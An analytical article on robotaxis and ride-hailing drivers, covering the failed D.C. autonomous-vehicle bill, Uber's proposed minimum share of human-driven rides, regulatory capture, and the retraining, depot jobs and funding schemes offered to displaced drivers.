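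*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the revised bill that Allen published on 10 November. The bill allowed 200 robotaxis per operator and 800 across the city, and gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. Rogers's detailed list of the changes includes neither a minimum share of human-driven rides nor a right to a human driver.

Two days later, Allen's own committee killed the bill (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Uber had avoided a law it opposed but hadn't won the one it wanted. Unions and drivers had also opposed the bill, so Uber wasn't solely responsible for its defeat. Any new attempt will come under a different mayor, because Muriel Bowser leaves office in January 2027, according to the Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill*. Uber says it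 will promote hybrid networks in other states as they write their own laws.

### Uber's arguments and the objections

Uber argues that without a law requiring a minimum share of human-driven rides, robotaxis would displace drivers too suddenly, give Waymo a monopoly and leave some places and passengers without service. These worries are reasonable, but such a law may not be the best way to address any of them.

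Uber accepts in its white paper that some drivers will lose work and calls for a long transition, Axios reported. The pace matters to drivers, but a limit on the number of robotaxis would also slow the change. At Uber's ratio of four drivers per robotaxi, the 800 cars allowed under the revised D.C. bill would have done the work of about 3,200 drivers, or 9% of the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. That limit would have applied to Uber's partners as well as Waymo.

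One advantage of a minimum share over a fixed limit is that the number of robotaxis can rise with demand, so legislators don't have to guess how many a city will need. They could get the same benefit by limiting robotaxis to 15% of all rides in a city, whichever app provided them. Driverless-only networks could then compete for part of that 15%.

Waymo responds to the monopoly argument by saying that it already operates alongside human-driven apps in several cities without a law requiring hybrid networks. San Francisco supports this, since Uber still had most of the market there in February 2026. But that could change once Waymo has several times as many cars. Waymo's response also doesn't address drivers whose pay falls while both apps are running.

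According to Ride AI, Waymo says it does not object to hybrid networks in principle but opposes requiring any one kind of network. Its partnership with Uber is consistent with that position.

Uber is right that a badly designed law can reduce competition. The original D.C. bill would have charged a new operator $6 million before its first paid ride, which is a bigger obstacle for a start-up than for Alphabet. The revised bill cut the application fee to $15,000 and replaced the permit fee with $750 per car, so an operator with 200 cars would have paid $165,000. New Jersey's bill would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis, according to Axios. Requiring a minimum share of human-driven rides could also reduce competition, because only companies with many drivers could run a robotaxi app.

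The law article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) recommends other ways to prevent a monopoly. Regulators could let any qualified company enter the market, ban contracts that lock partners in, and give riders access to competing networks in one place. Passengers could then compare a Waymo with an Uber without either company having to change its business. Banning lock-in contracts might be a problem for Uber, since Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta are available only through Uber's app and Waabi's are meant to be too.

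Uber is right that some places and passengers will need human drivers for a long time. At a D.C. Council hearing in July, Waymo's policy lead admitted that the company had not yet found a wheelchair-accessible vehicle that worked with its sensors, Ride AI reported.

But a platform could meet an 85% rule without sending any drivers to outlying neighbourhoods, as long as it had enough human-driven rides in the centre. The revised D.C. bill would have dealt with the problem more directly by requiring operators to spread their cars across all eight wards according to demand and to make 20% of their fleets wheelchair-accessible by 2034.

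Gao's New York simulation gives Uber's proposal better support. In the simulation, outer areas lost the most service as drivers quit. Limiting robotaxis to 15% of rides would probably keep more drivers on the road. But the simulated company already offered robotaxis and human drivers on one app, so the benefit would come from the limit, not from combining the two.

### The charge of regulatory capture

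Greg Rogers of the Innovation Majority Institute, a think tank that follows self-driving policy, calls Uber's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company or industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argues that forcing one business model on the market would let the company that controls it charge everyone else for access.

In the earlier example of a $20 ride, Uber kept $6 and the robotaxi's owner received $14. The owner of a $75,000 car with $200 of other daily costs needs about $9.64 a trip to break even at 25 trips a day, so $4.36 of the $14 is profit. If the owner can move the car to a driverless-only app, Uber has to leave the owner enough of that profit to stay with Uber. But if the law rules out such apps and Lyft has already filled its allowance of driverless rides, Uber could take nearly all of the $4.36.

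Competition between hybrid networks would limit this, and an owner could still send its cars to another state. But Rogers's objection is hard to dismiss as general hostility to regulation, because Rogers called the revised D.C. bill, with its caps, fees and bargaining rights, the most comprehensive framework yet from any city or state.

Uber's executives are fairly open about the strategy. Sachin Kansal, its chief product officer, said Uber was "laying down the race tracks" for companies that develop self-driving systems, rather than competing with them. The 85% rule would restrict Uber very little at first. Robotaxis provided less than 0.5% of its trips, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by HRD. Uber would therefore be far below the 15% limit overall, while Waymo's own app could not operate at all.

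Uber's concern for drivers does not extend to protecting jobs in general. It announced about 3,300 corporate job cuts, nearly 10% of its workforce, in the same week in September that its lobbying made headlines (Gunn, 2026, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*).

Waymo is pursuing its own interests too. It spent more than $1 million lobbying the federal government between April and June 2026, more than double what it had spent a year earlier and close to Uber's total, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). States generally regulate commercial ride-hailing, so a human-share rule would naturally fall to them, but a federal law could limit what they may require. eWeek reported that senators were still divided in 2026 over how much power to leave the states.

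### Would the rule help drivers anyway?

A driver in a city that robotaxis have not reached would almost certainly be better off with an 85% rule than with no limit on robotaxis, even though Uber wants the rule out of self-interest. The rule would stop robotaxis from taking most of the quiet hours, which full-time drivers depend on.

The rule would help drivers less than it might seem in a city that already has many robotaxis. If every app in San Francisco had been a hybrid network in February 2026, an 85% rule would have limited robotaxis to 15% of rides, and Waymo alone had about 16%. Drivers would have kept almost the same share of the work as they had without the rule, but it would have protected them from further losses. The largest immediate change would have been for Waymo's passengers, who would have had to book through an app that also had human drivers.

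Drivers could also lose bargaining power. With Waymo's app gone, Uber would face less competition for passengers and could charge more, but it would not have to pass the extra money on to drivers. Competition may have pushed Uber and Lyft to take a smaller share of fares in San Francisco. The 85% draft would set a minimum share of human-driven rides, but drivers would still need a separate rule or a union contract to protect their pay.

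Uber's motive matters most for predicting how long it will support the rule. In a city with a million rides a week, requiring human drivers for 85% of rides would leave room for about 860 robotaxis making 25 trips a day each. Splitting the 120,000 committed cars evenly among 28 cities would give each city nearly 4,300, far more than Uber could use under the rule in a city that size. The former Uber executive's remark about drivers having to lose reflects this conflict. With that many cars on the way, Uber can support a limit for a few years but is unlikely to do so permanently.

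### When the three years end

If New Jersey adopted the rule at the start of 2027, the rule would expire at the start of 2030, the year Uber and its fleet partners can take up their option on 40,000 more Rivians. Starting from 2,000 driverless cars at the end of 2027, Uber would have 8,000 when the rule expired if it doubled its fleet each year, or 18,000 if it tripled it. The limit would therefore end at about the time Uber began to need more driverless rides than it allowed.

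When the rule ends, drivers could face the sudden displacement that Uber says it wants to prevent. In the example city with a million rides a week, drivers have at least 850,000 of them under the rule. If robotaxis went from 15% to 40% of rides in the year after the rule ended, and demand stayed the same, drivers would be left with 600,000 rides, a loss of 29%. Companies would have had three years to prepare, so they could add cars faster than if the market had been open all along.

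Lowering the minimum gradually would fit Uber's argument better. If it fell from 85% to 80% in the fourth year, drivers would lose about 6% of their rides if demand held steady, and 6.25% growth in demand would offset the loss. Further cuts of five points a year would give drivers time to reduce their hours or find other work, and would let them know in advance what share of rides robotaxis could take.

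Drivers would also get more protection if the three years began with the first paid driverless ride. HRD describes the three years as a pilot period. If they ran alongside a pilot in which every robotaxi carried a safety operator, few companies would run large fleets, because operators cost too much. Much of the protection could expire before drivers needed it.

Three years is also short compared with the commitments drivers make. A driver who took out a five-year car loan when the rule began would still owe two years of payments when it ended. To keep the protection, drivers would have to persuade legislators to extend it, and by then Uber might well be lobbying against them.

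## What displaced drivers are being offered

A minimum share of human-driven rides would slow the loss of drivers' work but not make up for it. So far, companies have mainly offered drivers small paid tasks on their phones and jobs looking after robotaxis. Some lawmakers and unions also want robotaxi companies to pay for retraining.

To replace driving, other work would need to pay about as much, let people choose their hours, and be easy to start. It would also need to be in the same city and have enough openings for most of the people who need it. A well-paid job with fixed shifts doesn't replace driving for a parent who works only during school hours.

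| | Driving | AI-training tasks | Robotaxi depot job in Nashville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $24.41 an hour on average, before car costs | Up to $1 for uploading a menu | $16.62 to $20.27 an hour, plus benefits |
| Hours | Driver's choice | Worker's choice, if there are tasks | Fixed shifts |
| Needed to start | Licence and a suitable car | Access to Uber's pilot | Diploma, experience and a clean driving record |
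| Location | Driver's own city | Anywhere in the United States | Nashville |
| Places | Millions worldwide | Unknown | About 70 |

### Training AI through the Uber app

In October 2025, Uber announced a US pilot of "digital tasks" that help train AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that drivers who opt in can record speech in particular languages or accents, upload documents or submit photos. According to SlashGear's *Uber Wants Drivers To Train AI While Waiting For Their Next Ride*, Uber had already tested the idea in India and adds the earnings to a driver's balance within 24 hours.

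Uber plans to open the tasks to all its drivers and couriers but has given no date, according to Entrepreneur's *Uber Is Piloting a New Way for Drivers to Make Extra Cash*. It also has not said how many people can take part in the pilot, TechRound reported.

Uber says that pay depends on how complex a task is and how long it takes. In the best-known example, drivers earn up to $1 for uploading a Spanish-language menu. If each upload took three minutes, a driver could earn $20 an hour with no car costs, which compares well with driving. If each took five minutes, the driver could earn $12 an hour.

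The supply of tasks is a bigger problem than the pay rate. Uber says the supply depends on "client needs", according to Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* (2025). The Daily Dot quoted online posts by people who had signed up and received only a handful of tasks. One had seen five tasks before Uber verified the account and none afterwards. A few posts don't establish what is typical, but replacing driving income would take a very large number of tasks. A driver who works 20 hours a week grosses about $488, which would take 488 one-dollar tasks to match. For the 8,000 drivers whose work Uber's planned 2,000 robotaxis would do, that comes to about 3.9 million tasks a week.

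Drivers may not be able to use the tasks to fill unpaid waiting time. Fortune described them as work for the gaps between trips, but Capital Brief reported that Uber won't let drivers do them while driving or waiting for a ride. If Capital Brief is right, drivers would have to do them in their free time.

Some drivers may also wonder whether they are training their replacements. Uber told Axios that the tasks are unrelated to its robotaxi partnerships. They come from Uber AI Solutions, which sells training data and whose clients include the self-driving companies Aurora and Tier IV. Photos might help train a self-driving car, but recordings of accents would not.

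Uber also has better-paid AI work, but it is white-collar gig work. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, interviewed four contractors in Uber's AI-training business. They described high pay and chaotic scheduling, and Uber had recently let two of them go. A driver with the right skills might do well there, but most people can't count on having whatever expertise a client wants.

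### Jobs servicing robotaxis

Robotaxis need people to clean, charge, inspect and repair them. The clearest example of drivers moving into this work is at Lyft, whose subsidiary Flexdrive looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville, Tennessee.

Flexdrive's advertisement for a *Fleet Operations Associate (Day Shift)* at the Nashville depot offers $16.62 to $20.27 an hour, or about $34,600 to $42,200 a year full-time. The job comes with health insurance, a pension plan with company contributions and 15 days of paid leave. A driver who grosses the national average of $24.41 an hour and spends $6 of it on the car keeps about $18.40, almost exactly the middle of the depot's range. With the benefits, many drivers would probably be better off at the depot.

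The hours are much less flexible. The day shift falls between 6:30 a.m. and 3 p.m., while Lyft's *Fleet Operations Associate (Afternoon & Overnight Shift)* advertises work between 2:30 p.m. and 10 p.m. Both can include weekends and holidays. Applicants need a high school diploma, one to two years of related experience and a driving record with no major violations in the past three years. They must also be able to lift 50 pounds. Unlike drivers, they don't need a car that meets a ride-hailing company's standards.

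Some former drivers like the change. Chauncy Thompson, who inspects, charges and cleans the cars, prefers the depot partly for its consistent hours. Jonathan Baines, who drove for Lyft for more than ten years, misses talking to passengers but enjoys the new work more. He still drives for Lyft outside working hours. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Lyft arranged the interviews with these workers, so unhappy workers were unlikely to appear in them.

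Lyft has made a real effort to hire drivers, but the numbers are small. In *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*, Flexdrive's chief executive, Parks (2026), wrote that half of the full-time jobs filled so far had gone to current or former Lyft drivers, who get priority for interviews. Flexdrive had 32 signed offers by 14 April 2026, according to the Nashville Business Journal, so about 16 drivers had found jobs there. It planned to create just over 70 jobs in the Nashville area during the year, including management positions. If half went to drivers, about 35 would have jobs.

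Flexdrive built the depot to charge hundreds of robotaxis. The table compares 70 full-time jobs with the driver work that robotaxi fleets of different sizes would replace. It uses Uber's ratio of four drivers per robotaxi and the earlier estimate that a robotaxi making 17.5 trips a day does 79 hours of a driver's work a week. It assumes that human drivers would otherwise have provided all the rides.

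| Robotaxis at the depot | Drivers whose work they do | Drivers for each depot job | Share of drivers' hours that the jobs replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 6 | 35% |
| 300 | 1,200 | 17 | 12% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 29 | 7% |

The share of hours is the fairer measure, because one full-time depot job provides as many hours as two average drivers now work. By that measure, 300 robotaxis would still remove about eight hours of driving for every hour of depot work. A larger fleet might need more staff than Flexdrive has announced, but replacing the lost hours would take several times as many jobs.

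Waymo's head of public policy, Justin Kintz, was more optimistic, telling Fortune in March 2026 that the company's investments were creating trade jobs and others that don't require a college degree. The investments do create such jobs, including for people who build charging stations, but much of that construction work ends when the station opens, and a driver can't start work as an electrician without training. The same article cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2030. By Uber's ratio, they would do the work of 140,000 drivers. If every 300 cars supported 70 depot jobs, the fleet would support about 8,200.

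Remote assistance is even less likely to employ many local drivers. Remote assistants watch rides on a screen and help when a car gets into difficulty. The Nashville Scene reported that many of these jobs don't have to be in the city where the cars operate, and the new robotaxi jobs are generally more technical than driving. For robotaxis to save money, there also have to be fewer assistants than cars. Otherwise the company would be paying someone for every hour each car ran, much as it would with a safety operator.

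In its white paper, Uber predicts new jobs in maintenance, fleet management and remote operations but says they are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". This admission helps Uber argue for a slower, hybrid transition, but Nashville's numbers suggest that it is correct and probably an understatement.

### When drivers' benefits depend on fares

Robotaxis could also reduce funding for the benefits of drivers who keep working. Suppose a city adds a 3% charge to fares for human-driven rides to pay for drivers' health coverage. With 100,000 rides a week at $20 each, the charge raises $60,000 a week. If robotaxis take 25,000 of those rides, the charge raises $45,000 a week.

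This matters most if the number of drivers falls more slowly than the number of rides. If 2,000 drivers stay but each gets fewer trips, the money available per driver falls from $30 a week to $22.50. The city could raise the charge to 4% to restore the $60,000, but human-driven rides would cost more and some passengers might switch to robotaxis, shrinking the fund again. Insurance against road injuries would be easier to fund, because drivers who make fewer trips should also have fewer accidents.

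Better protection for drivers can also make it more profitable to replace them. In the earlier example of a $20 ride, a driver received $14, while a robotaxi making 25 trips a day cost $9.64 a trip to own and run, so replacing the driver saved $4.36. If a new law made companies pay $2 a ride towards drivers' benefits, the saving would rise to $6.36. Each robotaxi would then save an extra $18,250 a year.

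This saving is why Uber warns that robotaxi companies may favour cities with high labour costs, but it isn't a good reason to give drivers fewer benefits. If the same $2 were charged on robotaxi rides, the saving would return to $4.36 and the benefits fund would keep its income as rides moved from drivers to robotaxis. Uber says regulation should treat both kinds of ride as parts of one system, which is consistent with such a charge, but it doesn't propose one.

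### Charges on robotaxis and funds for drivers

Washington, D.C., considered one of the most detailed plans for making robotaxi companies help pay for their effect on drivers. The Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), which Charles Allen introduced with two other council members in May, included a tax of 15 cents a mile. The tax and the companies' fees would have covered the cost of running the programme, with half of the rest going to public transport and half to education and training for ride-hailing drivers who had lost work or were at risk of losing it. The city would also have had to publish a study of job losses within 180 days of the law taking effect.

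Allen's November revision offered drivers much less. Rogers reported that it halved the tax to 7.5 cents a mile and gave only a quarter of the fund to retraining drivers, for the first three years. After that, that share would have gone to transport for disabled people.

The difference is large even on a rough calculation. Suppose an operator has 200 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day, and each does the work of four drivers. Before the programme's own costs, three years of charges would have provided the following amounts for each of those 800 drivers:

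| Version | From the mileage tax | From fees | Total per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $3,080 | $3,750 | $6,830 |
| November | $770 | $50 | $820 |

The original sum could have paid for a substantial course. But more than half of it came from the $6 million in fees, so lowering the fees, which were a barrier for small companies, also took money away from drivers.

The revised bill would also have trained drivers for jobs in the self-driving industry. At 70 jobs for every 300 cars, the 800 robotaxis it allowed across the city would have supported fewer than 200 depot jobs, so most retrained drivers would have needed work in another industry. To improve the new jobs, the bill would have given independent contractors who maintained robotaxis or their chargers the right to bargain collectively.

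Companies objected to the mileage tax at the bill's July hearing, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Business and community groups wanted a fee on each trip instead. For a robotaxi that drives 150 miles and makes 25 trips a day, the original tax would have come to $22.50 a day, or 90 cents a trip. A 90-cent trip fee would raise the same amount, but it wouldn't discourage companies from running empty cars, which was one of the tax's purposes. A mileage tax, however, makes long trips to outlying neighbourhoods more expensive to provide.

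Other needs, such as road repair, would also compete with drivers for the money. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* points out that electric robotaxis don't pay petrol tax, which helps to fund roads. If a city taxes them to repair its streets, it can't also spend that revenue on retraining drivers.

The D.C. bill died in committee. Atlanta drivers are still demanding a ride fee, and Britain's GMB union a levy. Waymo has voluntarily offered a $20 million fund. By Uber's ratio, Waymo's 4,000 cars do the work of roughly 16,000 drivers. If the whole fund were split equally among those drivers, each would get about $1,250.

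Wage insurance could do more for drivers than a training course. It tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. If a driver who earned $20 an hour after expenses took a depot job at $17, a scheme covering half the difference would add $1.50 an hour, or about $3,100 a year for full-time work. The main difficulty is that a driver's real earnings depend on car costs, which are hard to check. A scheme for people who change jobs would also miss a driver who stayed on the app but lost half of the available trips.

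Portable benefits belong to the worker and can receive contributions from several companies. They would suit a driver who works for both Uber and Lyft, or who leaves for a depot job. But if companies paid in only when a driver completed a trip, contributions would still fall as robotaxis took more rides. Adding a charge to robotaxi rides would solve that problem, though passengers might end up paying it.

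Uber's white paper recommends neither of these. The D.C. bill would have spent the drivers' share of its fund on training.

### What Uber has pledged

In its white paper, Uber makes no specific pledge of money to displaced drivers and no binding promise of jobs or income. It promises to support research, but otherwise says only that it is "engaging in efforts to support this transition", without describing the efforts. It calls for new worker protections and help finding other work, but leaves governments, companies and workers' representatives to design them together.

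Helping drivers directly would be expensive at the scale Uber is planning. The 120,000 committed robotaxis could do the work of roughly 480,000 drivers. Giving each of those drivers $5,000 would cost $2.4 billion, nearly a quarter of the $10 billion plan. Setting aside 1% of the plan would provide about $210 per driver.
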